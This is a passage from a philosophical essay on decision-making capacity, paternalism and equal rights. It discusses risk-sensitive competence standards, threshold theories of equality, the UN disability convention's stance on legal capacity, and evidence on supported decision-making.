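The change protects patients with unusual values but makes things harder for patients whose values are changing. A magician who no longer wants to be a magician faces a higher standard because his decision does not fit his old plan, even though the ability to revise a plan is part of what makes him competent. Roberts answers that holding him to the higher standard is more like requiring him to live by his own values than preventing him from doing so. But someone has to judge whether those values are still his. In the example, a psychiatrist makes that judgment based on the magician's card tricks and his reluctance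 to let anyone help with his taxes.

### Disagreement in disguise

Ruth's surgeon recommended the amputation. If he also estimates the danger, sets the standard of competence and assesses her against it, he can turn his disagreement with her into a finding that she is incompetent. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications on whether the standard should rise with the risk. Of these, 22 supported a rising standard, and 11 objected that it is paternalistic or open to paternalistic abuse. One critic, Mark Wicclair, warned that doctors who favour paternalism might set standards "arbitrarily and unattainably high". If they did, a promise never to overrule competent patients would give very little protection, because doctors could keep it by calling everyone they overruled incompetent. Wicclair also feared the opposite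 abuse, in which a badly confused patient passes because she agrees with her doctor.

Other critics say that a standard that rises with risk does not measure competence. Hawkins and Charland compare the patient to a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her skill is the same whether she is cooking breakfast or taking the entrance test for chef school. Bromwich and Millum describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life and consistently agrees to it. She can't follow the case for an extra X-ray, which has a small chance of catching a misdiagnosis but carries a tiny long-term cancer risk and a fee. Doctors who set the standard by risk could judge her competent to decide about the X-ray, which she doesn't understand, but not about the surgery, which she does.

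They also find it odd to call a patient capable of agreeing but not of refusing. If only her agreement counts, it is hard to see how the decision is hers. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, treat competence as the ability to make a certain kind of decision, whichever way the patient decides.

Brock replied that the rising standard would be empty only if disagreement were enough to make a patient incompetent, but the assessor must also find something wrong with how she understands or reasons. A patient who scored 80 could refuse the amputation, however foolish the surgeon thought her. This protects her, but only if the surgeon estimates the risk honestly. If the surgeon raised the estimated chance of death from 70% to 90%, the required score would rise to 85 and she would fail.

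The oddity about agreeing and refusing is easier to remove. Den Hartogh suggests that a refusal may give doctors a reason to check a patient's competence, but that the result should apply whether the patient agrees or refuses. He also thinks a fixed standard would be more intrusive overall, because doctors would have to test every patient, even those whose competence nobody had reason to doubt.

Twelve of the publications that Berens and Kim reviewed would keep the standard fixed and require only stronger evidence when the stakes are high. This could make a practical difference for Ruth, though some authors doubt that it makes any. Suppose the fixed standard is 50 and her doctors are 85% sure she is above it. They might accept that level of certainty for the cream but want more for the amputation. Further tests could then settle the matter in her favour, whereas if the standard itself rose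 to 75 for the amputation, a true score of 60 would fall short however much she was tested.

Another way to end the disguise is to ask separately whether the patient is competent and whether doctors should do as she says. A doctor who wanted to overrule Ruth would then have to admit that he was overruling a competent woman. Patients might not welcome the critics' proposal, because it allows doctors to override competent refusals openly. According to seven publications in the review, competence alone does not give a patient authority.

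Bromwich and Millum separate two rights, the power to consent and the claim not to be overruled for one's own good. The power to consent requires only the ability to value things, which many people with dementia keep. The claim not to be overruled also requires the ability to be responsible for what one does. In their example, Medhi, who has moderate dementia and has given blood for years, can validly agree to give it again, and nobody has a good reason to stop him. He can also validly agree to join a risky early drug trial. But he wrongly believes that the drug will cure his leukaemia and can't take responsibility for the choice, so others may step in to protect him. On this view, the danger gives others a reason to interfere without changing his abilities.

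On this account, people should be free from paternalism because they can accept the consequences of their choices, whether or not they choose well. Someone who can understand a risk and take responsibility for it may refuse help against all good advice, though Bromwich and Millum allow a minor intrusion to prevent a grave harm. This resembles Darwall's idea that authority belongs to those who can answer for themselves. The account leaves open how much a person must understand to take responsibility. In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan (2023) think that small changes cannot fix the standard approach.

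### What if everyone decides badly?

Nearly all theorists of competence agree that most ordinary adults must count as competent, and they reject any theory that implies otherwise. This limits how demanding a test of competence can be. Buchanan and Brock wanted patients to appreciate what it would feel like to live with each outcome. But psychologists have found that most people are poor at predicting their own feelings, and Hawkins and Charland note that requiring this kind of appreciation could classify too many people as incompetent. If the right to decide came from deciding well, it would be strange to adjust the test until nearly everyone passed.

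The American philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people make predictable mistakes about how to reach their own goals. They give too much weight to the present, expect bad luck to happen to someone else, and choose differently when the same options are worded differently. A smoker who wants to see his grandchildren grow up, for example, is acting against his own goal. Because warnings often fail to stop such smokers, Conly would ban cigarettes. She calls this coercive paternalism. It is a form of hard paternalism because the ban applies even to smokers who know the risks.

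Conly does not want the state to choose people's goals for them. She thinks a policy must serve aims people already have, and it must work. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be at least as efficient as any alternative. She prefers bans to "nudges", which steer people towards an option while leaving the others open. She says nudges often fail and can be manipulative, whereas a ban is at least transparent.

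The most obvious reply is that legislators make the same mistakes as everyone else, and tobacco companies can lobby them. Conly can answer that people reason better about a temptation when they are not facing it. A committee can spend several months studying statistics about cigarettes, without the craving that affects a smoker's decision. This answer deals well with haste and weakness of will, but it is less convincing about lobbying and gives no general reason to trust governments.

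People also want different things. One smoker may know the risks and still prefer forty years with cigarettes to fifty without. A ban frustrates his goals to serve other people's, and Conly has to accept this as a drawback of general laws. Feinberg would say the ban violates the man's sovereignty, even if it helps others. Followers of Mill will add that adults may never learn to manage their own lives if the state protects them from their mistakes. Conly thinks that banning a few dangerous products leaves people with plenty of choices to practise on. This is probably true of cigarettes, but it would become less true as the state banned more products.

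Quong would object that such laws insult citizens by treating them as incompetent. Conly replies that everyone makes these mistakes, including the people who write the laws, so nobody has to look down on anyone else. That makes her reply stronger than the one Bob's doctor could give.

Conly's evidence is strongest where people agree on the goal and researchers can measure how far they fall short, as with smoking or saving for old age. It is much weaker for choices such as whom to marry or whether to have children, where there is no agreed way to count mistakes. Conly would leave people free to make these choices, but that freedom is closer to home rule than to Feinberg's sovereignty, because it lasts only as long as interference would do more harm than good.

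### The toddler's refusal

A two-year-old who needs an operation may scream that she doesn't want it, but no one treats her refusal as final. Hawkins and Charland observe that pretending small children can decide for themselves doesn't help them, and Feinberg and Darwall would agree. Anyone who holds that every person has full authority from birth, whatever their abilities, would have to explain why her parents may consent to the operation for her.

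Bromwich and Millum point out that a toddler has a right against bodily harm but can't waive it, and that she may own toys but can't give them away. By the age of eight she can buy a toy with her pocket money or agree to a hug, and years later she will be able to refuse an operation. She was a person all along, so her growing abilities must be at least part of what gives her the authority to decide.

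But the authority to decide about a child's operation does not depend on whether the child is right. Suppose the operation turns out to be unnecessary, so she was right to scream "no". Her parents were still entitled to decide, whereas an adult would have been entitled to refuse even a necessary operation. Nor does the authority pass to whoever judges best. The paediatrician next door may know far more about the operation than the child's parents do, but the surgeon still needs the parents' permission.

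## Why do people of unequal ability have equal rights?

In 1979 the American philosopher Daniel Wikler noticed that the usual reason for overruling some adults could apply to nearly everyone. His paper, "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded", used the standard term at the time for people with what is now called mild intellectual disability. Guardians and courts sometimes stop such people from signing contracts or managing their own money, on the ground that others understand these things better. If people of average ability may overrule them for that reason, why may gifted people not overrule people of average ability?

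In a hypothetical family, Leo has a mild intellectual disability and wants to borrow £5,000 at a very high rate of interest. His sister Nina has the legal power to stop him. Nina, whose abilities are average, wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. Their gifted cousin Vera has read the restaurant's accounts and can see that it will fail. Leo's IQ is 65, Nina's is 100 and Vera's is 135, so by this imperfect measure Vera is as far above Nina as Nina is above Leo. Vera could probably save Nina more money than Nina saves Leo, yet hardly anyone thinks Vera should have the legal power to stop her.

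A few writers partly agree with Vera. Cofnas, in *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*, starts from Conly's case for coercive paternalism but adds that people also make mistakes because they lack general intelligence, which varies continuously from person to person. He thinks that more intelligent people can reason better about other people's interests as well as their own in certain contexts, and that coercion may sometimes be appropriate to protect the less intelligent from self-destructive mistakes. Cofnas can't claim, as Conly could, that such bans insult nobody because everyone makes the same errors.

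Anyone who thinks Nina should keep her veto over Leo, but that Vera should not have one over Nina, has to find a difference between the two cases other than the size of the gap in ability. Wikler looked for that difference in the meaning of competence.

### Better than others, or good enough

On the comparative conception, competence is relative to other people, like being tall. Nina is competent compared with Leo but incompetent compared with Vera. On the threshold conception, competence means having enough ability, like being able to reach a shelf. Anyone who can reach two metres can take a jar from a shelf at that height, and being able to reach higher gives no advantage.

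Nina can use the threshold conception to answer Vera. If managing an ordinary adult life takes a certain amount of intelligence, Nina has enough, even though Vera has more. But the threshold conception also makes Nina's case against Leo harder to prove. She has to show that he doesn't understand loans well enough, whereas on the comparative conception she would only have to show that she understands them better. If he does understand them well enough, her better understanding gives her no more authority over him than Vera has over her.

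Wikler pointed out that the ability a task demands depends partly on how society has arranged the task. A loan agreement might run to forty pages, with the penalty for late payment on page 31. Or the law might require a one-page agreement in plain words, cap the interest and give borrowers two weeks to change their minds. Someone who is incompetent to sign the long agreement could be competent to sign the short one.

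Wikler came back to this in a 2009 chapter, which Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence* quotes. He observed that people with a mild or even moderate intellectual disability often do not feel dull living on certain farms, but do as soon as they move to the city. The majority arrange society to suit themselves, and "their less-bright peers become incompetent". The authorities then restrict the rights of these less bright people to protect them in surroundings that have become dangerous. Nina is safe from this only while people like her are in the majority, and Wikler asked what would happen to her if most people enhanced their intelligence.

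Simpler arrangements have drawbacks. A cap on interest may leave some people unable to borrow at all, and a two-week wait is a nuisance for Vera, who understood the contract in four minutes. So where to set the threshold depends partly on how to share burdens between people who find a task easy and people who find it hard. Leo may have a fair complaint even if every test of his ability is accurate. If a one-page form would have inconvenienced other people very little, his disability is only part of the reason he can't borrow. This complaint has limits, since no redesign will make it easy to choose between two cancer treatments with uncertain side effects.

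### Points inside a circle

The American philosopher John Rawls addressed a related problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that people are entitled to equal justice if they have, to a minimum degree, the capacities to form a conception of their own good and to have a sense of justice. People have these capacities to different degrees. To explain how they could still be equal, Rawls used the idea of a range property, which all things within a certain range have equally, even if they differ in where they fall within that range.

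His example was a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1 and is centred on the origin of a graph, a point (x, y) is inside it when x² + y² is less than 1. The sum is 0.05 for the point (0.1, 0.2) and 0.97 for (0.9, 0.4), so both are inside. The first is close to the centre and the second is close to the edge, but neither is more inside the circle than the other. The point (0.9, 0.5), with a sum of 1.06, is outside.

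The circle shows that equal rights can be based on unequal abilities without contradiction, but not why rights should depend on being inside the circle rather than on distance from the centre. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, compares such theories to a doctrine that tall is better than short and that beings over six feet tall are the first-class citizens of the moral universe. The doctrine is coherent, but if height gives beings their standing, its defenders ought to explain why someone seven feet tall does not have higher standing than someone just over six feet. Arneson finds no such explanation in Rawls, who also never says where the minimum lies.

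### Leo's complaint and Vera's

Leo and Vera could both object to a threshold, for different reasons. If Leo falls just below it, he can ask why he should lose the right to decide because of a tiny difference in ability. Vera can ask why the difference between her and Nina doesn't matter when the equally large difference between Nina and Leo matters so much. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes these objections and focuses on Leo's. The paper is about moral status, meaning how much a being's interests or rights count, but its arguments apply fairly well to the right to decide.

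Many philosophers would tell Leo that the threshold is vague, but harmlessly so. Almost everyone agrees that 3 is too young to vote and that 30 is too high a minimum age, and they might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* replies that a grey area has edges too, and that these are just as hard to justify as a sharp line. Vagueness does little harm when a parent lets the children play outside until it gets dark, but more is at stake in deciding who counts as a moral equal. Physics explains why water freezes at 0°C, and a school can choose a pass mark, but neither nature nor convention can settle where this threshold should be.

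The paper concludes that thresholds are arbitrary but unavoidable, and so should make only a moderate difference to beings on either side of them. It accepts the awkward result that if all persons are equal, they can't rank far above dolphins, because a dolphin may fall only just short of a young child. The same reasoning suggests that if Leo narrowly misses the standard, he should lose only a little of his say. Feinberg could not accept that, because he thought a person either is sovereign over a decision or isn't.

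Arneson (2014), in *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, presses Vera's objection by comparing himself with his cat. If he has a higher moral status than the cat because he has a greater capacity for rational agency, why doesn't Einstein have a higher status than he does? Arneson admits that philosophers have no adequate answer, but he finds the equality of persons so plausible that he thinks they should go on affirming it. On the account he favours, the range also has an upper limit, and creatures with capacities above it would have a status "akin to that of gods". He and Einstein are equals because Einstein's capacities are not great enough to put him above the range.

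Some philosophers try to do without a threshold. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses Shelly Kagan's view that any autonomy at all gives a being some standing, and that more autonomy brings stronger rights. This would satisfy Vera at Nina's expense, although Kagan ultimately defends a few fixed levels of status for practical reasons. Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons have desires about which of their own desires should move them to act, a feature that beings either have or lack. In reply, Arneson imagines deer that are ordinary except that, when they are in heat, they feel a brief revulsion at their own desire to graze and want it to stop. These deer have the feature, but it would be odd to call them persons because of it.

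Den Hartogh returns to hospital patients and asks what a "sufficiently competent" patient's competence is sufficient for. If the answer appeals to trust in her judgment, we are back to the comparative conception, and if it appeals to control of her own life, almost anyone who can choose counts as competent. Den Hartogh would have doctors stop sorting patients into competent and incompetent, and instead openly weigh a patient's abilities against the danger, the importance of the decision to her and the invasiveness of overruling her. This is more candid, but it gives up the threshold that prevented Vera from interfering in Nina's affairs.

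### When extra ability makes no difference

A defender of the threshold can say that ability beyond a certain point adds nothing. If this means that extra ability does not improve decisions, whether it is true depends on the task and on who the better judge is. Once Nina understands that her train ticket is non-refundable, Vera can't understand it any better. But Vera will invest better than Nina, and someone cleverer than Vera may do better still. For many of the decisions that matter most, the claim is probably untrue even among human beings.

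Followers of Kant can argue instead, without appealing to results, that people have their standing because they can set ends for themselves. On this view, a person does not have less of this capacity because others can set more sophisticated ends. Nina's choice was fully a choice, even though Vera would have made a better one.

To test this claim, Arneson imagines a creature with very little brain power that sets an end once every ten years, three times in its life, and the end is always to have lunch now. The creature can set ends, but few people would call it a person. Arneson concludes that what matters is the capacity to set sensible ends at a reasonable pace and to respond to complicated considerations, which people have to different degrees.

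The example shows that a person needs more than the bare ability to choose, but not that every further improvement matters. A defendant has to understand the charges before a court can fairly try her, which takes far more than being able to say "not guilty", but a law professor is no fitter to stand trial than a plumber. A Kantian needs to show that deciding for oneself also requires only a certain level of some ability. The most promising candidate for that ability is probably being able to answer for one's choices, which Darwall and, in a different way, Bromwich and Millum made central. If Nina understands what she stands to lose and can take responsibility for losing it, Vera's better forecast does not make Nina any less answerable. This defence would hold however much their abilities differed, but the Kantian still has to say how much understanding a person needs to be answerable.

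Even then, Vera's extra ability may still matter in some way. Christiano (2014) describes two views of differences in rational capacity among persons. The first accepts that they make people's status unequal in some respect but equal in another. The second treats differences above the threshold like differences in natural talent, which do not affect people's status but call for some kind of redistribution. On the second view, Vera's extra ability would give her no authority over Nina, and might give Nina a claim to her help.

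### The danger of ranking people

Even if Vera's extra ability would in principle justify giving her a veto, it might be a bad idea to let anyone hand out vetoes on this basis. Arneson points out that the relevant abilities have many dimensions and are hard to measure. Someone who does well on one dimension may do badly on another, or may have been tested on an unusual day. The people doing the measuring are also prone to prejudice, which he thinks matters especially in politics and government. On this argument, equal rights are a sensible policy because people can't reliably sort each other by ability.

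The argument weakens as the sorting becomes more reliable. If officials could pick the better judge from a pair of adults 60 times in 100, a law giving control to the person they picked would put the worse judge in charge the other 40 times. The law would also attract people who wanted control for reasons of their own and who would have an interest in how the tests were written. If officials were right 99 times in 100 and nobody could corrupt them, there would be much less to fear. Large differences in ability are also easier to detect than small ones, so the argument is weaker against giving Vera control over Nina than against giving it to a neighbour who is only slightly cleverer than Nina.

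Although den Hartogh rejects the threshold in theory, he accepts that people easily mistake someone's real interests. He calls this the strongest argument for making the right to decide depend on ability alone, at least in law. But Arneson doubts that most people insist on equality only because they fear such mistakes. He thinks his own right to live as he chooses counts for as much as anyone else's, although nobody disputes that many people are more intelligent than he is.

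### Declining to look

Ian Carter developed opacity respect, the idea that Cholbi borrowed, to explain why people of unequal ability are equals. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that once people clearly have the minimum of agency, respecting them means treating them as "opaque" and paying attention only to their outward features as agents.

This explains why Vera can't appeal to the gap between herself and Nina. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) says that there can be moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying that people differ in the abilities beneath it. To give Vera a veto because of the difference, somebody would first have to look past the range property and grade Nina as a decision-maker. Respect for Nina forbids that even if the test is perfectly accurate and the examiner perfectly honest, so Carter's argument, unlike the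 argument from abuse, does not rely on human error or dishonesty.

People grade each other constantly. Universities mark exams, and Nina would choose the better of two accountants. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, Carter (2019) responds to the worry that his view would absurdly rule this out by distinguishing two versions of it. One requires only the state to treat citizens as opaque. The other requires individuals to treat each other's basic capacities for agency as opaque, and the state to ignore certain further capacities as well. Under either version, a private firm could presumably test an accountant's arithmetic. Under the state-only version, Vera could form any opinion of Nina she liked, but the state could not give her a veto based on it.

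Sometimes a difference in ability is obvious without anyone looking for it. If Vera has a shelf of prizes and Nina has lost money on three restaurants, their relatives already know who judges better. Carter's rule can then protect Nina only if it also forbids people to act on what they know, which makes it more demanding. Refusing to pry is easy to recognise as respect, but ignoring an obvious fact while Nina loses her savings needs a further reason, such as the one the Kantians offer.

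Carter's view also has trouble with the minimum, because checking whether someone has reached it means looking at their abilities. Doctors can limit such checks by presuming that adults are competent until there is reason for doubt. Den Hartogh thinks people need this presumption to treat each other as moral equals. A pass-or-fail test also reveals less than a score does. Jackson needed to know whether JB understood her situation well enough, not how she compared with other patients.

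Leo might still ask why measuring Nina's abilities would be disrespectful when doctors have been measuring his for years. Carter can reply that this kind of respect is a response to agency, and that someone without enough agency needs protection more than privacy. But that assumes the minimum marks an important moral difference, which Leo disputes. Opacity respect gives people a reason to ignore differences above the minimum once they have set it, but no guidance on where to set it. It also allows them to keep examining Leo until he passes the test.

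## Can everyone be given the right to decide, with no test of ability?

Governments could answer Leo by abolishing the test of ability. In 2006 the United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and the committee that oversees it has told governments that adults should keep the legal right to decide, however weak their decision-making skills. Several countries have since rewritten their laws, and their experience is the fullest practical trial so far of the view that everyone has this right, whatever their abilities.

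### A test that protects foolish decisions

English law leaves people a lot of freedom to choose badly but still tests their ability to decide. Jackson decided JB's case under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under the Act, anyone who wants to make a decision for an adult must start by assuming that the adult has capacity. They must take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and they may not treat someone as incapable merely because the decision is unwise.

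To have capacity, a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Parliament kept these requirements modest. An explanation in simple words or pictures is enough, the person may forget the information soon afterwards, and any means of communication will do. Suppose a lender shows Leo two piles of coins, one for the £5,000 he would borrow and a much taller one for what he would repay. If he can follow this, compare the loan with going without, and say he still wants it, Nina can't use the Act to stop him just because the loan is terrible.

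The Act also requires that the inability result from an impairment of the mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it works, and this gives Leo a new grievance. Suppose Nina is so charmed by her friend that she cannot weigh the restaurant's accounts. Since she has no such impairment, she does not lack capacity under the Act, and Vera can't overrule her. If Leo's disability leaves him equally unable to weigh his loan, Nina may be able to step in. The Act protects Nina from Vera partly because only people with impairments can fail the test.

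When someone fails the test, other people decide in that person's best interests. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, consult carers where practicable, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose. They may use restraint only to prevent harm, and only in proportion to how likely and serious the harm is. In Groll's terms, the person's wishes can still be substantially decisive, but they no longer settle the question. Adults can keep more control by using the Act to refuse treatment in advance or to appoint someone to decide for them later.

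### A right without a test

Article 12 of the Convention gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is a person's standing in law to hold rights and exercise them by their own acts, such as signing a lease. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted the article in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*. It complained that most governments confuse legal capacity with mental capacity, or decision-making skill, and so take away the legal standing of people whose skills they judge to be poor. The Committee grounds legal capacity in status, holding that people have it "simply by virtue of being human".

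The Committee's vocabulary can be misleading. It uses the phrase "status approach" for one of three ways of denying legal capacity, all of which it rejects:

- *Status approach.* Officials stop Leo from borrowing because he has a diagnosis of intellectual disability.
- *Outcome approach.* Officials stop him because the loan is a bad one.
- *Functional approach.* Officials stop him because he can't understand or weigh the terms.

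The "status" in "status approach" is having a disability. The term therefore means almost the opposite of a status-based ground, which gives Leo the right to decide because he is a person. English law does not let officials conclude that someone lacks capacity from a diagnosis or an unwise choice alone, but it still uses a functional test of capacity.

The Committee's first objection to functional tests is that officials apply them in a way that discriminates against people with disabilities. Parliament could partly meet this objection by dropping the condition about impairments, so that people without one, such as Nina, could fail too. But people with intellectual disabilities would probably still fail far more often than others, and the Committee also condemns rules that discriminate only in their effects.

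The other reason is that assessors presume to know what goes on in someone's mind, and then deny the person a core human right on that basis. The objection to presuming this knowledge resembles the argument that people can't reliably sort each other by ability, and it weakens as the tests improve. The objection to denying the right would hold even if the tests were perfect, but it assumes that the right does not depend on ability, which defenders of the competence-based ground deny.

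The Committee wants governments to replace substitute decisions with support. *Experiences and perceptions of everyday decision-making in the lives of adults* defines supported decision-making as an arrangement in which a person chooses someone to help them decide but makes the final decision themselves. The help might come from a trusted friend who talks through the options, a bank that writes its forms in plain language, or someone who can interpret gestures that few others understand. The person may refuse help or change supporters. Third parties must be able to challenge a supporter who does not follow the person's wishes, and governments must guard against supporters who threaten or manipulate the person.

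English law also requires people to offer help first, so the two systems may treat Leo identically for some time. If the help doesn't work, the English Act allows somebody else to decide for him, whereas the Committee would leave the decision with him, including what it calls the right to take risks and make mistakes. The Committee thinks a government does not comply if it offers support but still lets others decide when support fails. It also rejects forced psychiatric treatment and holds that poor decision-making ability can't justify excluding anyone from voting.

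In *At the Interface Between Paradigms*, the legal scholar Peter Bartlett calls the Committee's approach controversial but warns against nostalgia for the older systems, since people under guardianship often find it extraordinarily oppressive. According to *Human Rights and Mental Health*, an editorial introducing a collection of articles, he thinks lawmakers could keep parts of the English Act in a system that complies with the Convention. He sees two difficulties, neither insurmountable. The whole English scheme depends on a test of mental capacity, and objective factors help determine a person's best interests.

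### What governments have changed

Colombian law used to presume that adults were capable unless they had a mental disorder or medical condition that affected their mental capacity. *Mental capacity in Colombia* explains that a court could take away the legal capacity of a person with such a condition through a process called interdiction. In 2019, Colombia replaced guardianship with supported decision-making. Peru had made a similar change in September 2018.

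Other rules did not change at the same time. Peru's 2017 regulation on clinical trials requires a legal representative's consent before people with psychosocial disabilities who cannot decide by themselves can take part. (A psychosocial disability is one connected with mental ill health.) *Governance of research involving people with psychosocial disabilities* suggests that researchers may therefore be leaving such people out of trials, or enrolling them on a representative's consent as before, which now breaches the Civil Code.

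Ireland has gone less far, because its courts can still appoint a representative to make decisions for someone. But under the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, which came into operation in April 2023, the state is to abolish wardship for adults, an old system in which courts treat a person as lacking capacity in every area of life. According to the National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the service's advocates had supported 49 wards through the process of leaving by the end of 2025.

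The Irish Supreme Court considered one such appointment in 2026. A judge had discharged a young woman, whom the court called Ava, from wardship and appointed a representative from an official panel, although her half-sister wanted the role for decisions about Ava's welfare. Some evidence suggested that Ava's wishes differed from the instructions that the official in charge of her affairs had given to the solicitor. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) reproduces Judge Hyland's conclusion that Ava did not need a separate lawyer, but that the official had to find out her will and preferences, as far as possible, and put them before the court. The court must then give effect to them as far as practicable. Irish Legal News reports that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles and will have to hear the application again.

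This gives Ava's wishes more weight than a simple best-interests rule would, but the law still allows a court to choose who decides for her. The Irish government defends that power. When it ratified the Convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to permit substitute decisions where they are necessary and subject to safeguards, according to a statement published by the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). It also reserved the right to make such decisions even if the article does not permit them. In August 2026, it told the UN committee that it would keep this position (The Irish Times, *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told*, 2026).

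Other governments have entered reservations about legal capacity too. At an event for the Convention's twentieth anniversary in August 2026, the UN's deputy human rights chief, Awa Dabo, could point only to "first steps" in Peru, Colombia, Costa Rica and Spain (UN Geneva, *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary*, 2026). The Committee has not softened its view. In 2025 it cited its 2014 comment against North Korea's guardianship laws (International Disability Alliance, 2025), and in August 2026 it adopted a new comment on political participation.

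### What support achieves

Evidence about support comes mostly from small projects and from psychiatry. In *Supported Decision Making in South America*, Vásquez Encalada, Bialik and Stober (2021) examined three pilots, with 23 adults in Colombia, 20 in Peru and 16 in Argentina. About half the participants in each pilot had intellectual disabilities and the rest had psychosocial disabilities. Facilitators helped participants describe the life they wanted and identify people who could support them. In Colombia, each person had five sessions of about two and a half hours.

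Some Colombian participants began to speak up for themselves, and their families changed how they helped. In Peru, participants with intellectual disabilities generally reported more autonomy but struggled to reach their goals, largely because they lacked effective support. The pilots were too small to show which elements worked. The Colombian evaluation did not cover decisions with legal consequences, and few such decisions arose in Peru. None of the three pilots included people with higher support needs, whose cases would be the hardest test of the Committee's view.

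*Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) reviews 140 articles about helping psychiatric patients take part in planning their treatment. The results were mixed for most outcomes but more encouraging for involuntary hospital admissions. Three recent randomised trials found that planning for a crisis in advance reduced these admissions compared with usual care, while an earlier study found no significant difference.

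Some findings were less favorable. After one psychiatric intensive care unit introduced such planning, staff secluded patients a third as often. The seclusions lasted much longer, though in a less restrictive setting. In another study, 4 of 13 patients who went into hospital with a crisis plan were coerced in ways their plans had explicitly ruled out.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial of this kind of support. The researchers recruited adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had been in hospital against their will within the past year. They randomly assigned half to be offered a peer worker, someone trained for the job who had also lived through mental illness. The peer worker helped them write an advance directive setting out early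 signs of relapse and the treatment they would want in a crisis. The other half received usual care and could write a directive on their own. The table gives the results after a year.

| | Offered a peer worker (196 people) | Usual care (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a directive | 107 (54.6%) | 14 (7.1%) |
| Entered a psychiatric hospital at least once | 70 (35.7%) | 79 (39.9%) |
| Entered under compulsion at least once | 53 (27.0%) | 79 (39.9%) |

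The difference in compulsory admissions was 13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 22. The difference in overall admissions could be due to chance. Everyone admitted to hospital in the usual-care group was admitted under compulsion at least once, whereas 17 of the 70 people admitted in the supported group went in only voluntarily. So support may have changed how people entered hospital more than whether they did. Only 29 people in the supported group used their directive in a crisis, which suggests that the document does not explain the whole effect. Perhaps the conversations with the peer worker also helped.

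This is good evidence that some compulsion is avoidable, but not that governments can do without a test, because the researchers enrolled only people whom a psychiatrist had found to have decision-making capacity and excluded anyone under the stricter form of French guardianship.

### Children, and people with no clear wishes

Young children are the clearest challenge to an unconditional right to decide, and the Committee does not give them that right. It says that Article 12 of the Convention protects people of every age, but for children it turns to Article 7, which makes the child's best interests a primary consideration and gives weight to the child's views according to "age and maturity". A disabled four-year-old is entitled to as much say as other four-year-olds, who do not have the final say over an operation.

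The Committee could reply that age limits do not single out a group for worse treatment, because everyone is a child once. This is a good answer to a charge of discrimination. But, as with the toddler who screams at her operation, the obvious reason people have legal power over their own medical care at thirty and not at four is still that their ability has grown.

Adults in a coma have no present wishes to support. When nobody can determine a person's will despite significant efforts, the Committee wants others to act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. Suppose a man who is unconscious after a crash had told his wife for years that he would never want machines to keep him alive. She can interpret his will with some confidence. English doctors would also consider his remarks, but they could weigh them against his chance of a good recovery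 unless he had made a valid advance refusal.

Critics object that this is substitute decision-making under another name, because the man's wife or doctors make the decision and attribute it to him. The objection is stronger if the ambulance crew found him with no papers and no one visits. His doctors will presumably treat him because most people want to live, but that guess about people in general is hard to distinguish from a judgment about his best interests.

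Advanced dementia can present the opposite problem of too many wishes to interpret. Suppose Edith saved for thirty years to pay for her granddaughter's training as a vet, but no longer remembers this and wants to give the money to a man who brings her cake. If he is manipulating her, the Committee's safeguards apply. If he isn't, her supporter has to choose between what Edith used to want and what she wants now. The Irish Act directs courts to her "past and present" will and preferences, which is no help when they conflict. Someone who chooses the older wish because it is wiser has gone back to judging her interests.

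Defenders can reply that hardly anybody decides alone. People rely on accountants, doctors and friends to understand their options, and the law still treats the resulting decisions as theirs. According to *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections*, a person's own abilities are only part of what goes into a decision, and supporters can supply the rest, including interpretation. Interpreters have to work out what the person wants, rather than what is good for them, as a guardian would. The unconscious man's wife could be right about what was good for him but wrong about what he wanted, and someone who knew him could challenge her on that.

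I would not dismiss this reply, though it proves less than it needs to.

The reply works where there is evidence of what the person wanted, since that evidence limits what an interpreter can claim. It also gives people like Edith a reason to write down their wishes early and to say when those wishes should take effect, as the Committee recommends. The reply works less well when there is less evidence. Unlike a client who can reject an accountant's advice, the man in the coma cannot reject an interpreter's claims.

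### People who clearly refuse

Severe anorexia raises a different difficulty. A starving woman might refuse a feeding tube, explain accurately that she will probably die, and say that she would rather die than gain weight. English doctors would ask whether her illness prevents her from using or weighing what she knows. If it does, they could consider feeding her in her best interests. If not, the Mental Capacity Act gives them no power to feed her against her will. But if a hospital is detaining her under the Mental Health Act 1983, its doctors may tube-feed her without her consent, as treatment for her mental disorder, whether or not she has capacity.

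The Committee would not allow doctors to feed her under either law. She has said what she wants, so nobody needs to interpret her will, and the Committee insists that doctors respect patients' decisions "at all times, including in crisis situations". Feeding her would overrule her explicit refusal, even if a supporter justified it as serving her wish to see her sister married in June.

The Committee defends its ban on forced treatment partly by citing evidence that such treatment is ineffective and has left people with deep pain and trauma. Where that is true, even a paternalist should object to forced treatment. But this defence depends on the treatment's results, so it would fail for any patient whose life forced treatment would save and who would later be glad of it. In her case, the Committee has to rely on her status alone and accept that she may die.

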